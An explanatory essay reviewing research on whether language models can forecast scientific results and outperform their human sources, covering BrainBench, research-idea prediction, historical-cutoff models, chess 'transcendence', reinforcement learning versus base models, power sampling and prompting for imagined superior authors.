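Average loss measures how well a model predicts both a finding and the wording around it. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to two versions of a text that differ only in the finding removes most of the effect of the wording. If the model gives the true version a higher probability, it has in effect predicted the result. Several groups have tested models this way, or by asking them what an experiment would show, and compared the models with human experts.

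### Real and altered abstracts

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with the same background and methods but a different result. They might change "increases" to "decreases", or swap the roles of two brain regions, and then adjust the other sentences so the abstract still made sense.

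The researchers measured each model's perplexity on both versions, instead of asking it a question, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as its choice. Suppose a model gives the correct word, "increases", a probability of 0.6 and the altered word, "decreases", 0.3, and predicts the other words equally well in both versions. In an abstract of 300 tokens, the average losses differ by only about 0.003 bits per token, but the model still chooses correctly.

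Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only the answers from the fifth of neuroscientists who rated their expertise highest on each abstract raised human accuracy to just 66.2%. If the models and the neuroscientists always stated their average accuracy as their confidence, their expected losses would be 0.69 and 0.95 bits per choice, compared with 1 bit for random guessing.

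Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, and base models beat their chat versions by roughly 3 percentage points. Further training on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022 raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score by another 3 points. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results, so they were using the background and methods as well as judging which finding sounded more natural.

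The papers might also have been in a model's training data. Luo and colleagues looked for passages that an ordinary compression program compresses badly but a model predicts very well, which suggests that the model has memorised them. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, for models with published training data, scientific articles scored about the same on this measure whether or not they were in that data. The measure can therefore detect text that appeared many times in training, but probably not an article that appeared once. Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early abstracts were more likely to have appeared online as preprints. A small model trained from scratch on earlier papers also beat the experts.

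### How much understanding the choice requires

Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) describe that small model in more detail in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*. They trained networks with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 model, only on neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022. The 124-million-parameter version matched the human experts on BrainBench, and the 774-million-parameter version beat them. Nobody would expect either network to run a neuroscience laboratory, so the benchmark must measure something much narrower than research ability.

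They also trained networks on the same publications with the characters reversed. These networks did just as well on BrainBench, although their perplexity was higher. The direction would make no difference to a perfect predictor, because the probability of a whole text is the same whichever end the calculation starts from. The experiment shows that real networks can pick up the regularities of neuroscience findings without reading anything like the way people do.

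Some of those regularities may come from how scientists write. Scientists already know the result when they write an abstract's opening sentences, and they choose background that leads up to it. If an abstract begins by explaining why a brain region might be important for memory, the study probably found that it was. A reader can use this clue without knowing why the region matters, but a scientist planning the experiment doesn't have it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) calls the BrainBench task easy for a related reason: each wrong answer is an edited copy of the right one. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) found that single words and pairs of words were enough to beat chance on some other tests for language models.

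BrainBench also counts the published abstract as the correct answer, though the abstract may be wrong. If a field tends to publish false findings that fit its expectations, a model that has learned those expectations will score well on those findings.

### Which research idea will work better

Wen and colleagues wanted a task closer to a decision researchers face. Each of their questions describes two methods for the same goal, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training, and asks which did better on most of a set of benchmarks. They collected 1,585 pairs from conference papers. At least one method in each pair appeared after 1 June 2024, when the training text of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended. The model could search for related papers, but only earlier ones.

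GPT-4.1 scored 51.4% without special training and 77.0% after training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs of methods. To score a point, it had to pick the right method twice, once with the descriptions in each order. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that guessed at random the first time and then repeated its choice would score 50%. The untrained models may therefore have had some ability, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than random guessing.

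The researchers also recruited 25 experts in language processing, who worked in groups of five on 45 of the pairs. The experts got 22 right by majority vote, while the trained system got 29. The best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, would have got 27.

The test best protected against leakage used 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and an existing method. Other researchers had spent over 100 hours on average implementing each idea, and none of the results were on the internet. The system predicted 21 correctly (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

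A system could succeed by choosing newer or more complicated methods. Wen and colleagues found that the accuracy of the system they tested hardly depended on whether the newer method had won, and that adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea didn't make it choose that idea. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts. Across the 289 they tested, the system averaged 81% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% on the rest. Shortcuts may explain part of the system's success, but probably not most of it.

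*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reports similar results for a model with only 8 billion parameters. After training on pairs of methods from public leaderboards, the model scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But the training and test methods came from the same years, so the smaller model could have learned how methods closely related to the test methods had performed. On papers from 2024 onwards in other fields, such as speech synthesis, the smaller model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Both scores are well above the 25% expected from a model that guesses at random twice and has to be right both times.

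In both studies, explicit reasoning helped less than one might expect. GPT-4.1 scored only 48.0% after training on its own written reasoning, which Wen and colleagues had filtered to keep only reasoning that led to correct answers. One version of the 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.7% although its written reasoning had become incoherent. Another tended to produce the justification that one idea was "more recent", even when the descriptions gave no dates. Luo and colleagues had suspected that forecasting in neuroscience depends more on many weak signals than on a chain of deductions. The same may be true of machine learning, where researchers also speak of having a feel for what will work.

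*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had GPT-5 predict 79 benchmark scores from 52 newly released papers before outside search engines had indexed them. Its predictions correlated at 0.78 with the real scores and were off by 14.1 points on average. When the researchers described their own project to GPT-5, it predicted that its own average error on their main test would be 16.0 points, and the actual error was 14.7.

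### Experiments on people and in the laboratory

Language models might do well at predicting social science results, because much of their training text describes how people react to things. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models could forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, about the same as the 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. GPT-3.5, released only a few months before GPT-4, had a correlation of 0.07.

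In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Hu and Lu predicted the outcomes of 276 experiments from well-known economics papers with 78% accuracy. Their system was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. A model's training data may well include accounts of famous experiments, so unpublished ones are a better test. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), research from 2024 found that GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of social-science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than experts.

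Predictions can correlate highly with results and still get the size of the effects wrong. A forecaster who overestimated every effect tenfold would have the same correlation as one who got them exactly right. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), a language model predicted the results of simulated experiments on negotiations and similar situations, and its predicted effects were on average 13.2 times as large as those in the simulations. The simulated people were themselves language models, so the model had failed to predict how copies of a language model would behave.

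Results in the natural sciences seem much harder to predict when the predictor isn't given two alternatives to choose between. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers that appeared after March 2025. Some questions are multiple-choice, while others require a description of the outcome or a number. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. Background notes written by experts improved the models' accuracy by about 3 points, but notes that the models wrote for themselves often reduced it. These models are now about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

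The experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how confident they said they were. In BrainBench, by contrast, models were more accurate when they were more confident. But Luo and colleagues measured confidence by the difference in perplexity between the two abstracts, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked chat models to rate their own confidence. A model's probabilities can contain useful information about its uncertainty that is missing from its written answers.

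This matters for choosing experiments because the rule that selected the control group in the earlier blood-pressure example compares the probabilities of different outcomes. It needs a forecaster whose probabilities reflect how uncertain each outcome is. If the forecaster were equally confident about everything, every experiment would look equally uninformative.

### Forecasting a result and conceiving the study

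In all these tests, people had already chosen the question and usually designed the experiment. Picking one of two possible results supplies at most one bit of information. Choosing one of a million experiments that a laboratory could run takes about 20 bits, and somebody has to think of the experiments first. A model could score 100% on BrainBench without proposing a study that a neuroscientist would want to run.

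Forecasting can help a system that generates ideas. Suppose it produces eight ideas and a forecaster compares them in a knockout tournament, picking the better idea in each pair 63.6% of the time, as Wen and colleagues' system did on unpublished work. The best idea has to win three rounds, so its chance of winning the tournament is 0.636³, or about 26%. A random choice would find it 12.5% of the time. But if all eight ideas are poor, even a perfect forecaster can only pick the least bad one.

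Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, makes the same distinction using Go. In remarks reproduced in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he says that AI systems can play Go at world-champion level, and asks whether one could have invented the game. He wants systems that come up with their own scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones.

### Models that stop at a certain year

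To test whether a model can come up with a discovery, we need a model that hasn't read about it. Researchers can wait for new discoveries, but these are rare, and it may take years to recognise their importance. They can also train a model only on old text and see whether it can reach ideas that came later.

Economists already use such models to keep later information out of financial forecasts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, describes one such family, with a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Other projects use much earlier cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM and a test on 2,344 historical events that measures the model's knowledge and checks for information from after its cutoff. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents talkie, the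 largest historical model of early 2026, which was trained on books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals.

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B (several versions) | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7 billion | 54 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

Levine and colleagues measured talkie's loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The loss was higher for events after 1930 than for earlier ones, especially for those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which it levelled off. Some of that rise must come from new names and words, since even a model that had predicted artificial satellites would have given the word "Sputnik" a low probability.

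Levine and colleagues also tested whether talkie and smaller historical models could write programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, after seeing a few examples. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understood inverse functions. Changing one character could also have been a lucky guess, but models of this kind improved slowly as they got larger.

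It is also hard to keep later text out of a historical model's training data. talkie, which was meant to learn only from earlier text, correctly named Franklin Roosevelt when asked who was president of the United States in 1936, and listed laws from his New Deal. Later text can get in because library records contain wrong dates and modern editions of old books can add new introductions. If a historical model produced a later theory, sceptics would reasonably want to search its training text for the theory before crediting the model with it.

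### The general relativity test

In February 2026 Hassabis proposed training an AI system only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Hassabis uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of people.

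The test is much harder than a BrainBench question about the same discovery. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, and general relativity later gave about 1.7. A BrainBench question could present two abstracts from 1915, one with each number, to a model trained on text up to 1911. Choosing 1.7 would be impressive, since the published literature favoured 0.83. But the model would not have had to come up with the theory, or even the idea that the earlier figure might be wrong.

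The results so far are poor. *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily based on reporting in *Nature*, describes how the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He described to it experimental findings that had puzzled physicists, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that had helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model mostly failed, even with this large hint. It did once suggest that light breaks up into separate pulses, which resembles Einstein's 1905 theory of light quanta. However, books from before 1900 also discuss Newton's theory that light consists of particles, so the model could have been repeating an old idea.

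These failures are weak evidence about a perfect predictor, because the models are far from perfect. The curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to modern text gives a reducible loss of about 0.41 nats per token for a model with talkie's size and amount of training text, compared with 0.25 for Chinchilla.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) argues that scale won't solve the problem. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Induction finds a general rule from many cases, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein had too few observations to find general relativity by induction, and he could not have deduced its starting assumptions, because the deduction starts from them. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model might derive the theory's consequences if given those assumptions, but considers it "structurally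 incapable" of proposing them.

This argument explains well why finding patterns in measurements would not have been enough, but it is less convincing as a limit on learning from text. Text written up to 1911 would give a model few useful measurements of gravity, but it would include centuries of scientists proposing explanations, among them Einstein's work on special relativity. The model could learn abduction from those examples. The argument also can't rule out abduction in a perfect predictor, which has to use any explanation it could work out.

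There is better evidence that present methods often miss the underlying law. Zhang reports an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave a model many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits but arrived at a different, incorrect law for each solar system.

Even a perfect predictor might not name general relativity first. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström proposed a simpler relativistic theory of gravity in 1912 and improved it the next year, and his theory might have seemed more likely to be right to someone in 1911. A fair test would let the model propose several theories and check them against what astronomers already knew. They had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Nordström's theory gets this shift wrong, but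 Einstein showed in November 1915 that general relativity gets it right.

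## Experiments on whether a predictor can surpass the people it learned from

The historical models were weak predictors, but according to a common objection, better prediction would not have helped them much. A model that has learned what people write will write the same things, including their usual mistakes. If most physicists in 1911 would have stayed close to Newton's theory, most of the papers the model produces will too.

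A perfect predictor's samples would reproduce human mistakes, but predicting the text can take more skill than the samples show. Suppose that 30% of the pupils in a school forget to carry when they add, so they get 75 for 47 + 38. A perfect predictor of their exercise books that doesn't know which pupil is writing will make this mistake in 30% of its samples. But the books also contain the teacher's marks. The predictor has to predict a cross after 75 and a tick after 85, and to do this for sums it has never seen, it must be able to add. In science, referees' reports and published corrections serve the same purpose as the teacher's marks.

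Instead of asking the model to write as a better author, a user can try to draw out this hidden skill by changing how words are sampled from the model's predictions, or by generating many samples and keeping the best.

### Chess players who make different mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the objection. Suppose several experts each answer every question equally often. Sampling faithfully from a perfect predictor of their answers is like picking an expert at random each time. The model's average score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

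A model can exceed this limit if the user lowers the temperature, a setting written τ. The sampling program raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature near zero makes the model almost always choose the most probable option.

Suppose three chess players each face the same three positions. Ann blunders in the first, Ben in the second and Cal in the third, and otherwise they all find the best move. Two of the three play the best move in every position, so a perfect predictor gives it a probability of 2/3. At a temperature of 0.5 this rises to

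(2/3)² / ((2/3)² + (1/3)²) = 4/5

and at 0.1 it rises to 99.9%. The model then plays all three positions correctly almost every time, which none of the players can do. In effect, the players have voted on each move.

The vote fails when players share a mistake. If Ann and Ben both make the same blunder in the first position, the best move has a probability of 1/3, and lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduces it to 0.1%.

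Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human chess games from the website Lichess. They gave the models neither a board nor the rules, and trained each model only on games between players rated at or below a certain cap. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

| Highest player rating in the training games | Model's rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
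|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No clear improvement on 1500 |

A player with a 450-point advantage should score about 93% against the weaker player, so the first model was far better than anyone whose games it had learned from. It was this strong only at low temperatures. Lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions, as we would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

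Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its training games were less diverse. A player rated 1000 is like a 1500-rated player who often slips, and a vote cancels the slips. Players rated 1500 differ from those rated 2000 in more than how often they slip. If 1500-rated players all miss the same deep idea, a vote among them will miss it too. In positions that came up often, players' moves did vary less in the games with higher rating caps. But this measurement mostly covered openings and endgames, and three models are too few to establish the cause.

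The researchers themselves caution that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list averaging as one of three ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, had simulated experts write paragraphs about it with some of the facts wrong, and trained language models on the paragraphs.

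In the first experiment, each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely answer, it was right more than 80% of the time. The right answer can be the most common one without being a majority. If the other 80% of the experts' answers are spread evenly over 50 wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only 1.6%, compared with 20% for the right one.

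In the second experiment, the experts had specialities and wrote more often about the facts they knew. With enough specialists, Abreu and colleagues' model was almost always right, although each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Specialisation can help a predictor surpass the experts even when people outside a subject share the same misconceptions. Suppose a biologist and a physicist are each always right about their own subject and always wrong about the other's, so that each is right half the time overall. If the biologist writes 90% of the text about biology and the physicist writes 90% of the text about physics, a perfect predictor is right 90% of the time, even when sampled faithfully. The proof in *Transcendence* doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every expert writes equally often about every question.

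The third experiment used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who directed a film and another might know where that director was born, but neither would know both facts. A model with about a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote down the linking fact first, its accuracy rose to over 60%. The model had learned how to combine facts by training on 80,000 examples in which both facts came from the same expert's subject, and its accuracy increased with the number of examples.

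Combining facts from separate papers can produce discoveries. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tend to have unusually viscous blood. He suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, which hardly anyone working on either subject had considered. A perfect predictor would have to make such connections whenever they affected what people wrote next.

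But Swanson also had to notice that the two subjects belonged together, whereas the questions in the experiment specified which facts to combine. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model learns to do something none of its sources could.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything

The models that do research today were trained with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. If reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, the model must have learned those abilities from prediction, and its research successes support the argument that perfect prediction implies the ability to do research. If reinforcement learning creates the abilities, those successes are much weaker evidence.

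Researchers often study this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92%. In the invented figures below, a model improves at k = 1 but gets worse at k = 256.

| Model | Success per attempt on problem A | Success per attempt on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
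|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

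A base model might sometimes reach the right number by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that the base model rarely got right. For 24 of them, at least one solution contained correct reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a solution has to pass a set of tests. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that when an attempt counts only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, reinforcement learning helps at every value of k, the number of attempts allowed.

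### Finding better answers without more training

If the base model can already produce good solutions, a better sampling method might produce them more often. Karan and Du (2025) proposed power sampling in *Reasoning with Sampling*. It raises the probability of a whole answer to a power, usually 4, whereas lowering the temperature does this one token at a time.

The difference matters when the most likely first word is shared by several answers that are each less likely than an answer starting with another word. Suppose a model has four possible answers. One begins with "Assume" and has a probability of 0.4, and the other three begin with "Let" and have a probability of 0.2 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the model starts with "Let" 84% of the time, because "Let" has a total probability of 0.6. Power sampling gives "Assume" a weight of 0.4⁴ and "Let" a weight of only 3 × 0.2⁴, so the model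 starts with "Assume" 84% of the time.

Nobody can calculate these weights for every possible long answer, so Karan and Du used an approximation. Their program writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point, and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version, usually the one the base model gives a higher probability, without checking whether either is correct. The program repeats this many times, which takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

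| Method, with a 7-billion-parameter model | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and did better in programming, although lowering the temperature had already produced most of the improvement. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that a simpler method could largely match these gains by writing several answers at once and regularly discarding the less probable ones.

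Power sampling works less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2024 problems, power sampling scored 9.6%, compared with 16.7% for always choosing the most probable token and 23.1% for reinforcement learning.

They then let the base model write most of each solution, but used the reinforcement-learning model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred at only about 4% of positions, yet they recovered 90.5% of reinforcement learning's gain on four years of problems. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. So the base model could carry out most of the reasoning but made poor choices at a few important points. Those choices may be the difficult part, much as choosing an experiment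 can be harder than running it.

### When training reaches new problems

Other experiments have looked for problems that a model can solve only after reinforcement learning. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 models trained this way with the models they started from, which could already reason at length. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from being right more reliably. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the models with reinforcement learning had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up.

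Training can do more when a task combines skills that the model already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model several ways of transforming a string of letters. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply these transformations in sequence, in combinations it had never seen, while further next-token training on the same data did not. In a similar experiment, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped with long combinations only if the model had already been trained on some short ones.

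*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning never increased the number of problems of this length that the models could solve in 128 attempts. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations let the models solve more of the longer problems. Training on problems that were much too hard didn't help.

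This makes sense because reinforcement learning usually compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the successful ones more likely. If every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, avoided this by first showing the model a few worked solutions to problems at or beyond its limit. Their models' average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points above the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the worked solutions came from a teacher, so the models didn't discover those methods themselves.

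The gains may also be larger in tasks that involve many steps and outside information. *KARL* (2026) reports that an AI agent did better in two attempts after reinforcement learning than its starting model did in sixteen. But sixteen attempts is a weak test, since Yue and colleagues' base models sometimes needed hundreds to catch up. By contrast, *OMEGA* (2025) found that accuracy stayed near zero on most mathematics problems that required a new kind of strategy.

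These experiments suggest that prediction teaches models many of the skills they need, and that reinforcement learning makes those skills reliable and can extend them somewhat by combining them. Most of the models were small and had far less reinforcement learning than leading systems, so larger training runs may achieve more. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning helps create new abilities when it is combined with search, interaction or new information. Laboratory experiments could supply that information, but the model would not have learned it by predicting text.

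### Shared errors and the problem of selection

Averaging helps research when scientists make unrelated mistakes, such as slips in a calculation, but does harm when a whole field is wrong. In 1980 nearly all doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, but we now know that a bacterium causes many of them. If 5% of medical texts had blamed an infection, which is a generous assumption, a perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 would also blame an infection 5% of the time. At a temperature of 1/4, it would do so about once in 130,000 samples.

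Taking a vote among many samples from the same model has the same problem, because the samples are not independent experts. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) notes that repeated answers can form a stable but incorrect consensus.

A perfect predictor might still contain evidence against the consensus. If the text described a trial of antibiotics for ulcers, the outcome would depend on what caused the ulcers, not on what doctors believed. The predictor might therefore assign a surprisingly high probability to a successful trial, even if the essays it generated still attributed ulcers to stress. Someone would discover this only if they thought to ask about antibiotics.

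Collecting many samples keeps the unusual ideas that a vote would remove, but somebody has to find the good ones. Yue and colleagues point out that pass@k measures what a model can reach, not how useful it is in practice, because a user may fail to pick out the correct answer. Suppose one sample in 1,000 contains the right explanation for a disease. With 2,300 samples, there is a 90% chance that at least one is right. If a reviewer accepts 90% of right explanations and only 5% of wrong ones, the reviewer will accept about 2 right explanations and 115 wrong ones, and a laboratory will have to test them all to tell them apart. If the samples were formal proofs, a computer could check all 2,300, and only one would need to be correct.

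## Whether prompting for a superior author elicits real research

Generating and testing thousands of samples takes a lot of resources. A less demanding approach is to choose preceding text that makes good samples more likely. A user could type the heading of a paper by a brilliant researcher, or by a researcher in the year 2060, and let the model write the rest. If the model accurately predicts what such a person would write, the result might be better than anything in its training text.

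Sutskever suggested something similar in March 2023, when Patel said to him that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. He proposed asking the network what "a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. He said such a person might not exist, but a good enough network could probably extrapolate how they would behave. When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people, because predicting what people write means working out how their thoughts and ideas lead to what they do. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

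*Simulators* (janus, 2022) compares a language model to the laws of physics, and the authors it imitates to the things that happen under those laws. On this view, a model can produce a fool's text as readily as an expert's. The essay quotes a Reddit user who got a correct answer by telling a model to simulate "a supersmart version of itself".

### Ability the model has and ability it lacks

janus also gives a limit. The skill of a simulated author is "bounded above but not below by the model's power".

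Yudkowsky's list of primes illustrates this. Suppose careless writers get the multiplication wrong in one line in ten, and careful writers in one line in a thousand. A model that can multiply could learn this pattern and continue the list as a writer who never makes a mistake, even if no such writer contributed to its training text. Sutskever had this kind of extrapolation in mind. But suppose the heading describes the writer as someone who can factor 600-digit numbers, and the next line begins with such a number. The model can finish the line correctly only if it can factor the number itself.

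A heading doesn't change the model's parameters. It can supply information, change which author the model predicts, or lead the model to write out more reasoning before it answers, but it can't add a method of factoring.

A perfect predictor has every ability that would improve its predictions, so this limit hardly affects it. It is harder to tell whether the heading would make the predictor predict what a superior author would write.

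### Who would write a heading dated 2060

Suppose that a model's training text ends in 2026, and a user types the title "A cure for high blood pressure", the name of a medical journal and the date 4 May 2060. A real researcher from 2060 is only one of the people who might have written that. By Bayes' rule,

P(origin | heading) = P(origin) × P(heading | origin) / P(heading)

The table uses invented figures.

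| Origin of the document | Probability before seeing the heading | Chance that such a document has this heading | Probability after seeing the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper from 2060 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% |
| Fiction set in the future | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 83% |
| Forgery or parody | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 8% |
| Older paper with a misprinted date | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000,000,000 | 8% |

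A real paper from 2060 is 1,000 times as likely as a piece of fiction to have this heading. But before seeing the heading, the model assigns fiction a million times the probability of a real paper from 2060, so fiction is still 1,000 times as likely afterward. Even a 2006 paper with two digits of its date swapped is a more likely source than a real paper from the future. The most likely continuation is therefore a medical paper as a novelist would imagine it, without a usable cure.

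Better prediction doesn't solve this problem. A weak model might continue the text as if the heading were true, but a perfect predictor would give each explanation for the heading its correct probability and would therefore usually write the fiction.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss this problem at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, because they hoped to use predictors to speed up AI safety research. They asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But it was erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it missed obvious clues, such as snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that the model treated text from the future as fiction.

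Hubinger and colleagues also tried naming a better author in the present. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report", which names a research group that works on the problem, GPT-3.5's output announced a full solution, but the text they print only outlines what the report will cover and doesn't give the solution. The new heading made the text more confident, but they say they can't tell whether it was the model's best attempt. An earlier draft got the same change with a future date, but they removed that example after further tests convinced them that the effect wasn't clearly real.

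### Making the heading more believable

One remedy is for the user to supply more evidence, such as news reports about the paper, detailed reviews by other scientists, and signs that it was still online on days other than April Fools' Day.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that developers label every training document with its true date and web address. A novelist can write "2060" in a story but can't change the developer's label. If the user puts the journal's address and the 2060 date in the label, the probability of a real paper rises from 0.08% to 99.9%, assuming that one document in a million has a false label of this kind. If one in a thousand does, the probability rises only to 45%.

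No label will help if the model has learned that its text never includes anything from after 2026, because the probability of a real future paper then starts at zero. Training on documents in order of date might prevent this, since the model would always be predicting text later than anything it had seen. But most of those predictions would cover short gaps, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether the skill would extend to gaps of decades.

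The model might also predict that the heading comes from a prompt. Its training text contains many examples of people trying to get answers out of language models, and a user hoping for a cure could very plausibly have written a heading like this one. The best prediction could then be the rest of the user's prompt. Hubinger and colleagues expected developers to deal with this problem anyway, because a model that only extends people's questions would make a poor product.

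Even a perfect predictor that treated the date as real would have to make up the results of future experiments, as it does for any trial that nobody has run. The heading would work better for eliciting a proof, because a predictor that assigned probability 1 to a correct proof coming next would have to write one.

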